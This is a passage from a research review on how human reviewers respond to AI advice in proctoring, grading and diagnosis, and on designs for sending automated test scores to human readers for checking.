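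None of these assumptions is safe. Proctors probably dismissed some true flags, especially after the revision, because under the new rule they have to dismiss a true flag if the copied text was out of view of both cameras. The opposite assumption, that every genuine flag is true, conflicts with the detector's 1% false-positive rate, which means that it wrongly flags one honest session in a hundred.

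Real false positives may also be harder to dismiss than planted ones. The planted alerts were in sessions where the detector had detected nothing unusual. A real false positive comes from typing that was unusual, perhaps because the person thought for a long time and then wrote quickly, or knew a phrase by heart. A proctor who reviews that moment may see something that resembles copying. If proctors dismiss real false positives half as often as planted ones, more than a quarter of upheld flags are still wrong after the revision, as the last row of the table shows.

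The detector's false-positive rate offers a partial check. If 1% of honest sessions are flagged and 18% of flags are false, Duolingo must be flagging about 5% or 6% of all sessions. If it flags only 2%, about half of the flags are false. The proctors dismissed 9% of the detector's own flags, so in that case they dismissed at most 18% of the false ones, and at least 45% of the flags they upheld were wrong. Duolingo could rule out some of these possibilities by publishing the number of sessions it flags. It would also need to explain how it measured the 1%. If it relied on proctors' decisions, it would have counted every false flag they upheld as correct, making the measured rate too low.

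The rise in dismissed genuine flags, from 9% to 13%, might be due to chance. It would be statistically significant at the usual threshold only if each round had at least about 470 genuine flags, and Belzak and colleagues don't report how many there were.

If all the genuine flags were true, the hit rate fell from 91% to 87% and the false-alarm rate fell from 50% to 29%. In signal detection terms, sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.3 to 1.7 and the criterion moved from about −0.7 to −0.3, so proctors required more evidence to uphold a flag and also got better at telling true flags from planted ones. If the revision had only made them stricter, they would have dismissed about 22% of true flags, not 13%, by the time their false-alarm rate reached 29%.

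This is the most encouraging result in the study. Telling proctors to look for evidence in the video could plausibly raise their sensitivity by directing them to information they had been neglecting. But the estimate is rough, and from uncertainty about the planted flags alone, the gain in d′ could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6. If some genuine flags were false, the proctors' real hit rates on true flags were probably higher than 91% and 87%, which would make both d′ values too low. If planted flags were easier to dismiss than real false positives, the values overstate how well proctors handle the detector's actual mistakes.

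Dismissals are also ambiguous, which matters when a company uses them to improve its software. Ortmann Lee gives an example from Duolingo's headphone detector. Proctors used to answer only whether to flag the test taker. If the detector had picked out a hearing aid, the fair answer was no, but the system could then record the detection as a mistake. Duolingo now asks proctors separately whether the software detected a headphone-like object and whether the person broke a rule.

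Copy-typing flags could create a similar problem under the new guidelines. A proctor might dismiss a flag because the test taker was clearly composing, or because the video was inconclusive. If the company labels both kinds of dismissed flags as honest typing when it trains the next detector, the detector may learn to ignore copying that doesn't show on camera.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

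The study has no control group. Duolingo gave its proctors the new guidelines and compared their decisions with earlier ones made months apart on different sessions. Anything else that changed in the meantime could have contributed, including staff turnover, further training or experience with copy-typing flags. Naismith and colleagues mention weekly quizzes on process changes, so being quizzed on the new rule may have influenced proctors as much as its wording did. In a talk, Ortmann Lee credits the change of text, which is plausible, but the study's design can't establish it. A single later round also can't show whether the improvement lasts once the instruction is no longer new.

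The researchers also assumed that the 170 sessions in each round were honest. This was reasonable, since neither the detector nor earlier proctors had found a reason to refuse a score. But a few test takers with certified sessions could still have copied, and if so, some of the upheld flags were right by accident. Belzak and colleagues call for future work with verified answers, larger samples and more kinds of flag.

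The last of these limits how far the result applies to other proctoring. Copy-typing flags are fairly hard to check because the software bases them on a typing rhythm that the reviewer can't see. Proctors would probably dismiss a much larger share of planted alerts about something visible, such as a second person in the room. The 50% and 71% figures therefore describe one kind of flag at one company and shouldn't be used as a general error rate for proctors.

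All three researchers worked for Duolingo, which owns the test, and the paper appeared in the works-in-progress volume of a measurement conference. Duolingo has an interest in showing that a simple change of wording fixed the problem. The finding that its trained proctors upheld half of the false alerts is easier to believe, because the company had no obvious interest in publishing it.

No replication seems to have appeared by October 2026. Ortmann Lee's talk repeats the 2025 results, and eAA's *Securing the Future of High-Stakes Testing* (2026), a notice for a webinar on the same security system, contains no new figures. A company that already has such a system could run a stronger test without much difficulty. It could assign proctors at random to the old or new guidelines, give both groups the same sessions, and include recordings of volunteers asked to copy. The proctors' decisions on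 the volunteers' sessions would show directly how many true flags the evidence rule causes them to dismiss.

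## Experiments in which graders and other reviewers were given wrong machine advice

Duolingo's proctors upheld 50% of the planted flags in one round and 29% in the next, but nobody reviewed the same sessions with a warning from a human colleague. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the error came from trusting a machine and how much from trusting any warning. To find out, researchers have to give people the same wrong advice and vary only its supposed source.

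### A wrong score from a colleague or an AI

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece to each regrade one exercise in their own subject. Each teacher saw a list marking the five answers as correct or incorrect, along with an initial grader's score of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the fair score was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair score was 2. The researchers randomly chose which version each teacher saw and whether they said the 5 came from a colleague or from an algorithmic grading system.

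The researchers then measured how far each teacher's own score was from the fair one:

gap = |teacher's score − fair score|

A teacher who kept the 5 had a gap of 3 points, and a teacher who followed the list had a gap of zero.

| First score of 5 | Mean gap, colleague's score | Mean gap, AI's score | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (fair score 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
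| Lenient (fair score 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the score was too harsh, the AI label made the gap 0.30 points (22%) larger, after adjustment for teachers' subject, county, age, experience and similar characteristics. Without adjustment, the difference was 0.20 points (14%). Both estimates are legitimate because chance decided which label a teacher saw. When the score was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference.

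The label effect is small compared with the error that teachers left in place under either label. If every teacher had kept the 5, the mean gap would have been 3 points. The gap was 46% of that after a harsh score from a colleague and 53% after one from the AI. For lenient scores, the figures were 64% for a colleague and 60% for the AI. Megalokonomou says in *EducationHQ*, an education news site, that "teachers are deferring to AI outputs without sufficiently questioning them". Teachers did only partly correct many wrong scores, but they deferred to a colleague nearly as much as to the AI.

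The main text of the paper doesn't report how many teachers left the 5 unchanged. The same mean gap could arise if half of them kept the 5 and the other half corrected it fully, or if everyone corrected it halfway. The difference matters to a testing programme because a second reviewer would often catch what the first one missed in the first case, while in the second both reviewers would probably stop short of the fair score.

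The suggested score may not explain the whole gap, because no group of teachers graded the exercise without one. Some teachers said they consider illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances when they grade. With or without a suggested score, a generous teacher would be closer to the fair score in the harsh version and further from it in the lenient version. This could explain why teachers corrected lenient errors less than harsh ones.

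Two further trials could fill this gap. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) is a registered experiment in which about 1,500 teachers get no AI suggestion, a suggested grade, or a suggested grade with a short rationale. Some of the suggestions are wrong, so the trial can measure whether teachers accept good advice and reject bad advice. In March 2026 the registry listed it as in development, with no results. *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) is a planned trial in which 3,000 teachers mark real handwritten work. A third use no AI, a third can use an ordinary chatbot, and a third get an assistant that gives either consistently fair or consistently harsh guidance. In April 2026 its registry entry listed no results, and data collection was due to end in July.

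### How firm the contrast between harsh and lenient scores is

Goulas and colleagues report that the label effect differs significantly between harsh and lenient scores when they analyse both versions in one model. The separate estimates differ by 0.41 points, but if their errors are unrelated, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −0.15 to 0.96, which includes zero. The lenient estimate is also imprecise, and its interval includes +0.30, the effect found for harsh scores. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that the AI label matters when a score is too harsh, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't matter when a score is too lenient.

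The researchers had also registered a simpler study, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024). They planned to divide 600 participants into two groups, one for each label, and measure how close teachers' grades were to the first grader's. The public entry doesn't mention harsh and lenient errors. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing their main comparison after seeing the data, so here it protects the comparison between labels better than the one between harsh and lenient errors.

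To find out why the label mattered, Goulas and colleagues asked teachers, after they had graded, to rate the first grader's ability, intentions, fairness and sense of responsibility, and how well they understood its reasoning. The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the label's effect passed through each rating. For harsh scores, they attribute 73% of the effect to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility. These shares must overlap, because they total more than 100%. The researchers conclude that teachers let a harsh AI score stand because they saw the AI as competent and accountable.

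This explanation doesn't fit well with the ratings themselves. An indirect effect is the product of two numbers:

indirect effect = (label's effect on the rating) × (rating's effect on the gap)

Teachers rated the AI's ability lower than the colleague's in both versions, although the difference was smaller for harsh scores. The first number should therefore be negative. The researchers report a positive product, so the second number would have to be negative too. That would mean teachers who thought the grader more able left smaller gaps, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were deferring to a competent machine. The statistical controls may reverse the difference in ratings, but the researchers don't mention this in the main text.

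The order of the questions is another problem, because a teacher who has just raised a 5 to an 8 has reason to rate the first grader poorly. The ratings may therefore result from the grading decision rather than cause it. Goulas and colleagues call the analysis suggestive for this reason, and they propose experiments that directly vary what teachers know about a grader's accuracy or accountability.

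For harsh scores, the label effect was significant among teachers under 51 (0.46 points), those with a master's or doctorate (0.44), humanities teachers (0.53) and those who rated their technological skills highly (0.49). It was close to zero among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those less confident with technology. A significant result in one group and not in another doesn't show that the groups differ, so these results don't establish that enthusiasts for technology make poor reviewers. The researchers also urge caution because some of the intervals overlap.

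The effect occurred even though the teachers were generally sceptical about AI grading. On a scale from −5 to +5, they averaged −1.0 for willingness to let AI grade and −1.3 for how ethically acceptable they found it.

The stakes were also far lower than in a high-stakes test. Each completed survey earned a charity €0.50, the median teacher took about seven minutes over the questionnaire, and no pupil's result depended on the answers. But the fair score was easy to find, because a teacher only had to count the correct answers and double the number. A real essay can't be scored this way, and Goulas and colleagues note that the resulting uncertainty, along with fatigue and time pressure, might make graders rely on the machine more or judge more independently.

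### What reviewers see beside the machine's answer

None of the other experiments here involved test scoring. The closest was in tutor training, and the others were in data annotation, fact-checking and radiology. They are useful because they varied things that the Greek experiment held constant, such as whether the machine's advice included reasons.

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether tutors had praised a pupil effectively, for instance by linking the praise to the pupil's effort. The researchers recruited the lay people through Prolific, a website for finding paid participants. Everyone judged 20 responses under each of five displays. One display had no AI advice, and the other four showed GPT-4's label, either alone or with highlighted phrases, written reasoning, or both. The researchers chose the items so that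 the AI was wrong on four of every 20.

| Share of judgements that were wrong | Tutors, AI wrong | Lay people, AI wrong | Tutors, AI right | Lay people, AI right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 52% | 54% | 25% | 22% |
| Label only | 66% | 76% | 21% | 13% |
| Label and highlighting | 65% | 79% | 20% | 10% |
| Label and reasoning | 75% | 80% | 16% | 12% |
| Label, highlighting and reasoning | 72% | 84% | 16% | 8% |

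Chen and colleagues define over-reliance as following a wrong suggestion, and under-reliance as rejecting a right one and making a mistake. By that measure, tutors over-relied on the bare label 66% of the time. But they got 52% of the same kind of item wrong with no AI advice, so the label accounts for only about 14 of the 66 percentage points. For lay people, it accounts for about 22 of 76.

As in Berger and colleagues' data, human errors were related to the AI's. Without seeing any advice, both groups were more than twice as likely to be wrong on the items the AI got wrong as on the others.

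Written reasoning made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Highlighting had no significant effect in either case. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved overall accuracy, which stayed below the AI's own 80% under every display. People spent about 6 or 7 seconds on an item with only a label and 10 to 13 seconds on one with an explanation.

Tutors rejected more of the AI's labels than lay people did, both wrong and right. When shown only the label, tutors rejected 34% of wrong labels and 21% of right ones, while lay people rejected 24% and 13%. If rejecting a wrong label counts as a hit and rejecting a right one as a false alarm, sensitivity (d′) comes to about 0.4 for both groups, so tutors were no better at telling wrong labels from right ones, despite their training.

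The same calculation without AI advice gives a d′ of about 0.65 for each group. This suggests that the labels made people less able to tell the AI's mistakes from its correct answers, as well as less inclined to disagree with it. The estimates are rough because they use group averages and each person saw only four wrong labels per display.

A display that withholds the machine's verdict may avoid this problem. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) used an AI fact-checker at Google DeepMind that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim, and gives a verdict with a confidence score. Paid raters checked sentences written by Google's Gemini model. In one set of experiments, the researchers showed different parts of the fact-checker's output to separate groups, with about 72 people in each of ten conditions. The main analysis covers 280 sentences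 on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time.

Unaided raters correctly judged 61.5% of the sentences that the fact-checker got wrong. Raters who saw its search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, correctly judged 64.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. On sentences the fact-checker got right, the same material raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%, a statistically significant gain. The signal detection measure d′ rose from about 0.85 to 1.2.

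Adding the verdict and reasoning helped raters more when the fact-checker was right, raising their accuracy to 86%. But they did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, so there was no overall gain. Showing a verdict with a confidence score had a similar effect, even though the score was fairly well calibrated and the display warned that the verdict might be wrong. A verdict alone did not significantly mislead raters. Two other displays, one with only search results and one with AI arguments for and against the sentence, neither helped nor harmed them.

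The quotations were the machine's evidence, like the matching passages that Duolingo shows its proctors, but raters could read them and draw a different conclusion. For other cheating flags, the equivalent would be showing the reviewer the relevant part of the recording without the software's suspicion score.

The benefit disappeared in a later round, with people from the same pool who had more practice. Unaided accuracy across all sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer improved accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences, and the full output, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, now reduced raters' odds of a correct judgement by about 27% compared with working alone. Professional test raters are probably closer to this practised group than to beginners, so a display that helps new staff might make experienced staff less accurate.

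### Effort, attitudes and the kind of mistake

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested a mild version of the situation that worried Sterz and colleagues, in which overriding a machine takes more work than agreeing with it. Each of the 2,784 online annotators saw ten tables from company reports, paired with greenhouse gas emissions figures that supposedly came from an AI, and decided whether each figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors in some. Half of the annotators only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, and the other half also had to enter the right one.

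The annotators who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer figures. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but a regression with controls found no difference in accuracy. The extra work therefore seems to have made people less willing to disagree with the AI without changing how well they judged it.

The type of error mattered far more. Annotators caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they had to apply the written rules to recognise. These rates come from ten tables, so one confusing table could change them considerably. Still, a scoring engine's mistakes are more likely to resemble the last kind, because it won't often misread a number but may give a fluent essay a high score for an argument that doesn't meet the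 rubric.

Beck and colleagues also varied whether the first three figures in the task were all correct or all wrong. This made no clear difference to how people judged the other seven. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of annotators also made no clear difference, but it was only £0.75 and most people had little chance of winning it.

A week before the task, 1,230 of the annotators answered questions about their attitudes to AI. Those who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors and were less accurate overall. Older annotators missed fewer errors than those under 35, which resembles the age pattern among the Greek teachers. Researchers cannot assign attitudes or ages at random, so other differences between the annotators may explain both results.

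In the tutoring experiment, by contrast, the more sceptical group was less accurate, perhaps because the AI was wrong less often. Four of the AI's figures were wrong in the seven tables that Beck and colleagues analysed, so people who tended to disagree were usually right. Only a fifth of the labels were wrong in the tutoring experiment, so disagreeing usually led to a mistake. If people had behaved the same way at every error rate, the tutors with the bare label would have been more accurate than the lay people when the AI was wrong on more than about 43% of items.

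Few testing programmes would use an engine that was wrong that often. At realistic error rates, a programme that recruited sceptics would probably catch more machine errors but introduce more human ones. Reviewers who were better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice would avoid this trade-off, but neither experiment found that people who generally distrust AI are better at this. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without AI figures, so they can't separate the errors the suggestions caused from those people would have made anyway.

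### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

Not all reviewers trust machines too much. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of the probability of disease. Some readings also included the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not seen. The researchers compared the results with the combined judgement of five specialists. The AI outperformed 78% of the radiologists on a standard measure of how well sick patients are ranked above healthy ones.

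Seeing the AI's estimate reduced the gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18% on average, but their diagnoses did not improve on average. Diagnoses got better when the AI gave a disease a very low probability and worse when it gave an intermediate one. Clinical history, which was independent evidence, reduced the average error of the radiologists' estimates by 4%.

Agarwal and colleagues explain the results with a model of how people combine their own evidence with the machine's:

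log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from own evidence)

The strength of the AI's evidence is the probability of its output if the patient has the disease, divided by the probability of that output if they do not. The weight a person gives to the AI's evidence is b, and the weight they give to their own is d. Someone who combines the evidence correctly has b and d both equal to 1, and counts only what the AI adds to their own evidence. The researchers define automation bias as b greater than d, which means giving the AI too much weight relative to one's own evidence. The radiologists did the opposite, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's evidence as entirely separate from their own, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

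Together, these two errors can make a person give the machine's advice too little weight and still move too far towards it. In an invented example, a proctor watches a recording and puts the odds of cheating at 2 to 1. Software that analysed the same recording then raises an alert. Taken alone, such an alert is three times as likely in a dishonest session as in an honest one. But most of what triggered it has already shaped the proctor's estimate, so the alert should multiply the odds by only 1.2.

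| How the proctor treats the alert (invented example) | Final odds of cheating | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only what it adds | 2.4 to 1 | 71% |
| Treats it as separate evidence, with half weight (b = 0.5) | 3.5 to 1 | 78% |
| Treats it as separate evidence, with full weight (b = 1) | 6 to 1 | 86% |

The proctor in the middle row neglects the machine by Agarwal and colleagues' definition, yet becomes too confident that the person cheated. In their theoretical analysis, a person whose only error was this neglect would always do at least as well with the AI's information as without it, and the harm comes from counting shared evidence twice.

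The experiments disagree partly because they measure different things. Agarwal and colleagues estimate how much weight people give the AI across all cases. Chen and colleagues count mistakes separately for right and wrong advice, and found that tutors rejected a fifth of the AI's right labels and followed two thirds of its wrong ones. A reviewer can therefore give the AI too little weight on average and still accept many of its errors.

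The situations also differed in ways that might matter. The radiologists read the kind of images they saw every day, averaged nearly three minutes per patient, and received a probability instead of a verdict. The people in the tutoring experiment decided in seconds, using short guidelines, and saw a label that was either right or wrong. Someone with a firm opinion has more reason to discount advice. Money does not seem to explain the difference, since a $120 bonus scheme for accuracy had no significant effect on the radiologists' results either.

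No experiment has tested these explanations against each other, and none of the five used trained raters on a live test. In all five, seeing the machine's answer changed people's judgement, even when they rated the machine poorly or gave it too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless training can correct the radiologists' errors, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who hasn't seen its estimate, and few to a radiologist who has. They count only diagnostic quality and the cost of the radiologists' time. A testing programme that followed the same reasoning would hide the engine's score from its human raters and would then have to decide which answers they should read.

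## Which machine scores are sent to a human: studies of routing and quality checks

A programme that hides the engine's score from its readers still has to choose which answers they read. They could read every answer, only those that the engine scores with low confidence, only those of test-takers near the pass mark, or a random sample. Each choice exposes some engine errors and misses others. A programme can also add answers with known scores to the readers' queues, but this mainly tests the readers.

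### Two scores and a third reading

The GRE used e-rater's score only to decide whether an essay needed another human reading, which it did if the score differed from the first reader's by more than a set threshold. An engine error therefore could not directly change the result. The main danger was that e-rater and the first reader would make the same error, because their scores would then agree and no one would reread the essay.

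ETS researchers Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014) tested how a faulty engine would affect scores under this rule in *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*. They deliberately biased e-rater to imitate an engine trained on weaker test takers. The need for extra readings rose by 5% to 8%, but the final writing scores agreed better with all-human scoring. A likely reason is that more essays got a second human reading. This suggests that the main effect of a biased engine under this design is to increase the programme's scoring costs.

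The risk is greater if the engine's score counts towards the result, as Breyer and colleagues later proposed for the GRE. If a programme averages the human and engine scores, an engine error that doesn't trigger another reading changes the test taker's result by half the error.

A lower threshold catches more of these errors but also sends more responses with sound scores for another reading. In the invented example below, ordinary differences between the reader's and the engine's scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

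| Size of the engine's error (invented example) | Extra reading if scores differ by more than 0.5 | Extra reading if scores differ by more than 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 10% |
| 0.5 points | 55% | 21% |
| 1 point | 80% | 50% |
| 1.5 points | 95% | 80% |

These figures assume blind second scoring. A reader who has seen the engine's score may move towards it:

reader's reported score = (1 − w) × reader's own score + w × engine's score

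Here w is the weight the reader gives to the engine. The difference between the two recorded scores shrinks by the same proportion. If w is 0.5, an engine error of 1.5 points produces an average difference of 0.75 points, and the chance of an extra reading at the one-point threshold falls from 80% to 20%. A weight of that size is plausible, because the Greek teachers who regraded a harsh AI score left about half of its error in place, although the score may not have caused all of the remaining error.

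A reader who sees the engine's score doesn't supply an independent second measurement. The two scores will agree more closely, and the programme may mistake this agreement for proof that the engine is accurate.

### Answers that the engine scores with low confidence

Reading every answer is expensive, and many programmes adopt engines to avoid it. *Balancing Cost and Quality* (2022) sets out the usual alternative. The engine gives each answer a score and a confidence value. The programme keeps the scores whose confidence reaches a threshold, and trained graders score the other answers. If the graders make no mistakes, then

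share of all answers still wrong = share the engine keeps × error rate among those it keeps

In *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested three ways to measure a language model's confidence in its grades, using about 4,100 answers to school science questions. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b marked each answer correct or incorrect and agreed with the human label 70% of the time. The researchers asked the model how confident it was, read the probability it assigned to its label, and checked whether it gave the same label on repeated runs. None of these measures was reliable enough alone.

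They therefore also grouped answers with similar meanings and checked whether people had given the answers in each group the same mark. Mixed marks suggested that the answers were ambiguous. A statistical model combined this check with the other measures into one confidence value. When the researchers set aside the 40% of answers with the lowest values, the language model was right on about 90% of the rest. That leaves about 6% of all answers wrong, compared with 30% without routing, so graders would see about four fifths of the errors.

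The method needs human marks for a sample of the same kind of answers, and Cong and colleagues used 10% of their data for this. Routing without such a sample seems to do much worse. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models using only the models' own confidence. On answers from the same science collection, a larger model than Cong and colleagues' could keep only about 20% of its scores with no more than 10% of those wrong, while Cong and colleagues' method kept 60% at that error rate. The two studies used different parts of the collection, so the human marks may not explain the whole difference.

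With an error limit of 5%, a programme could keep 11.5% of the larger model's scores and at most 19.5% from any of the seven. People would have to read at least four in five answers.

In *CHiL(L)Grader*, Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) also retrained their model on corrected answers after each batch. They report agreement as quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which penalises large differences more than small ones. A QWK of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. On a university data-mining exam, the model's QWK was 0.88 on the 35% of answers it scored without review and 0.54 on those it passed on for review. The test batch had only 131 answers, so the 0.88 is based on 46. The researchers also used the known correct grades in place of live graders, so the simulated review contained no human error.

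For Raikote and colleagues' model, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 on engineering answers cut the share of scores kept from 90% to 45% and increased the QWK from 0.67 to 0.84.

Low-confidence decisions can also go to a second model. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) tested this at Khan Academy, an online learning organisation, using 2,100 decisions about whether pupils had explained a mathematical idea. Small models made each decision and stated their confidence. Where confidence was low, larger models from the same companies decided again without seeing the first decision, and their decision replaced it.

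| Study and material | Share passed on | Quality of the scores the machine kept |
|---|---|---|
| Cong and colleagues, school science | 40% | 90% right |
| Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, school science, best result | About 80% | 95% right |
| Raikote and colleagues, data-mining exam | 65% | QWK 0.88 |
| Raikote and colleagues, school science, three batches | 64%, 57%, 52% | QWK 0.76, 0.41, 0.72 |
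| Burleigh, mathematics conversations, three small models | 7%, 13%, 47% | Kappa 0.83, 0.83, 0.87 |

Burleigh's best small model, Claude Haiku, passed only 7% of its decisions to the larger model. It agreed poorly with the human majority on those decisions (kappa 0.21), so its confidence did identify hard cases. But the agreement figures imply that roughly 120 of its about 175 errors were among the decisions it kept. The larger model also reached a kappa of only 0.47 on the hard cases.

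### Errors that the machine makes confidently

Language models often give wrong scores with high confidence, and confidence routing misses these errors. In Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues' tests, 86% of the confidence values, either stated by the models or derived from their word probabilities, were above 0.8, although the models were right only about 70% to 78% of the time. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found the same problem when models judged whether passages answer a search query. Every model had over 95% confidence in its yes-or-no labels, whether they were right or wrong.

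Running a model several times doesn't reliably expose its errors. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues ran each model five times per answer and took the majority decision. All five runs agreed on 89.5% of answers, yet the majority was wrong on about a quarter of all answers. Even if the majority was wrong every time the runs disagreed, more than half of the errors were unanimous.

Comparing marks from several models may not reveal the error either. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. All three models differed from the human mark in the same direction on 63% of the test assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors had been unrelated. In some of these cases the human mark may have been wrong, since each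 assignment had only one official mark. But the models agreed with each other most at the university where they agreed with the human marks least, so their agreement was a poor sign that a mark was right.

Karim, Wang and Yuan (2025), in *Beyond the Score*, give each essay a set of possible scores instead of one score with a confidence value. They use human-scored essays to adjust the sets so that about 90% contain the human score. A programme could send an essay to a reader whenever its set contains more than one score. But the 90% is an average over essays like those used for the adjustment, so the sets that miss the human score could be concentrated among a particular kind of writer.

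Routing is also a poor defence against a software fault. If an update made the engine apply the wrong rubric to a prompt, the engine could score every answer to that prompt wrongly with no drop in confidence.

### A random share read again

A random sample of answers is as likely to include the machine's confident errors as its other errors. US state programmes usually score 10% to 20% of answers twice, according to Palermo's *The Quest for Consistency*, a paper from the scoring company Measurement Incorporated.

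If a fault affects a share p of N answers, and people read a random share s again, the number of faulty answers they can expect to see is

faulty answers seen = N × p × s

Suppose an engine scores 100,000 answers, a fault affects 0.5% of them, and people reread a random 10%. They will see about 50 of the 500 faulty answers. The chance that they see at least one is 1 − (1 − s)^k, where s is the share of answers reread and k is the number of faulty answers. With only ten faulty answers, that chance is still 65%.

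A reader can see a faulty answer without discovering the fault, because readers and engines often disagree when nothing has gone wrong. If they normally give different scores to 30% of answers, the 10,000 second readings will produce about 3,000 disagreements, and chance will typically move that number up or down by about 46. The fault adds only about 35 disagreements, too few to notice in the total, since readers would have disagreed with the engine on 15 of the 50 faulty answers anyway.

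The same 50 answers are much easier to notice if they come from one prompt on one day:

| Invented example | All answers | One prompt on one day |
|---|---|---|
| Answers scored | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Answers read again | 10,000 | 100 |
| Faulty answers among them | 50 | 50 |
| Disagreements expected without the fault | 3,000 | 30 |
| Disagreements with the fault | 3,035 | 65 |
| Typical chance variation | 46 | 5 |

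In the right-hand column, the excess is more than seven times the typical chance variation. The direction of the disagreements would also help reveal the fault. Readers normally score some answers higher than the engine and others lower, but if the fault had lowered scores, the reader's score would be higher in nearly 60 of the 65 cases.

The programme can detect this pattern only if someone breaks the results down by prompt and date while there is still time to act, and only if each group has enough second readings. If the fault had affected a prompt with 20 answers, readers would have seen about two of them. This breakdown would not reveal faults that follow a style of writing across many prompts, and the programme would have to group the answers differently to find them.

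Random rereading corrects few scores by itself, because 450 of the 500 wrongly scored answers in the example are outside the sample. Palermo argues that correcting only the sampled answers is unfair. He describes two pupils who write equally good answers and both first receive a 0. One answer happens to be reread, and a supervisor raises it to 1, while the other stays at 0. Palermo recommends that programmes either score every answer twice or use the sample to measure consistency, and that they systematically rescore the answers most likely to be wrong.

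He also suggests discarding both scores and starting again when they clearly indicate an error, such as when they are two points apart. Some unfairness remains, because only answers in the sample can reveal such a gap. Once a sample points to a problem with a prompt or date, it would be fairer to have people score the whole group.

### Answers near a pass mark

On a test with a pass mark, a small scoring error matters most for test takers near that mark. A programme can have human raters reread the answers of everyone whose total falls within a few points of it. This finds small engine errors that would change the decision, including errors in scores the engine gave with high confidence. It misses any error large enough to move someone's total outside the range.

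Corsi and colleagues' results show how this could happen. The language models gave marks too close to the middle of the scale, overmarking assignments worth less than 50 by 11.6 points on average and undermarking first-class work, worth 70 or more, by 11.9. An assignment worth 36 that was overmarked by the average amount would receive about 48. British degree work usually needs 40 to pass, so rereading everything the machine marked between 37 and 43 would miss this undeserved pass.

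The range of scores sent for human review should extend to both sides of the pass mark. If people reread only narrow failures, they can correct scores that are too low but will never find a narrow pass that should have been a failure. They will also turn some deserved failures into passes, because a second reader's error can change the result only by raising the score.

### Pre-scored answers in the reader's queue

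All these designs depend on the human second readers. Programmes can test these readers by mixing in answers that have already been scored, without telling them which ones. Palermo calls these answers validity responses.

This check reveals readers who are careless, too harsh or drifting from the rubric, but it doesn't find engine errors in the live answers. A programme can run the same pre-scored answers through the engine after each software update. That would expose a fault that affects those answers, but not a fault on a new prompt, and the result means little if the developers trained the engine on the same answers.

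A few pre-scored answers give only a rough estimate of a reader's accuracy. If a reader scores 18 of 20 correctly, the 95% interval for their true accuracy runs from about 68% to 99%. If they score 180 of 200 correctly, the interval narrows to about 85% to 94%.

If readers normally see the engine's score, some of the pre-scored answers must show a wrong engine score, as in the experiment with false flags for proctors. Otherwise, a reader who always copied the engine would get a perfect result. The programme should also report accuracy on the wrongly scored answers separately, because a high overall figure can hide mistakes on them, as with Duolingo's accuracy checks.

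### Why one validation does not carry over

A programme sets its thresholds and sampling rates from data on how often the engine is wrong. With language models, those data may apply only to the conditions they came from. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies published between January 2022 and August 2025. Agreement between models and human raters ranged from a QWK of 0.00 to 0.97. The studies differed in their essays, models and human raters, so the range doesn't show which of these differences affected agreement.

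Corsi and colleagues kept more of this constant by having each model mark all three universities' assignments with the same type of prompt, adjusted only for local details such as the names of marking criteria. The best QWK from any model or combination of models was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. GPT-5.4 had the highest QWK of any single model at Cambridge and the lowest at the other two universities.

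Differences in the mix of strong and weak work accounted for only 12% of the gap in average error between Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge. Even among assignments that human markers had given marks in the 60s, the average error was 5.4 points at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge. The human markers may have been less consistent at one university than at another, but the study could not check this.

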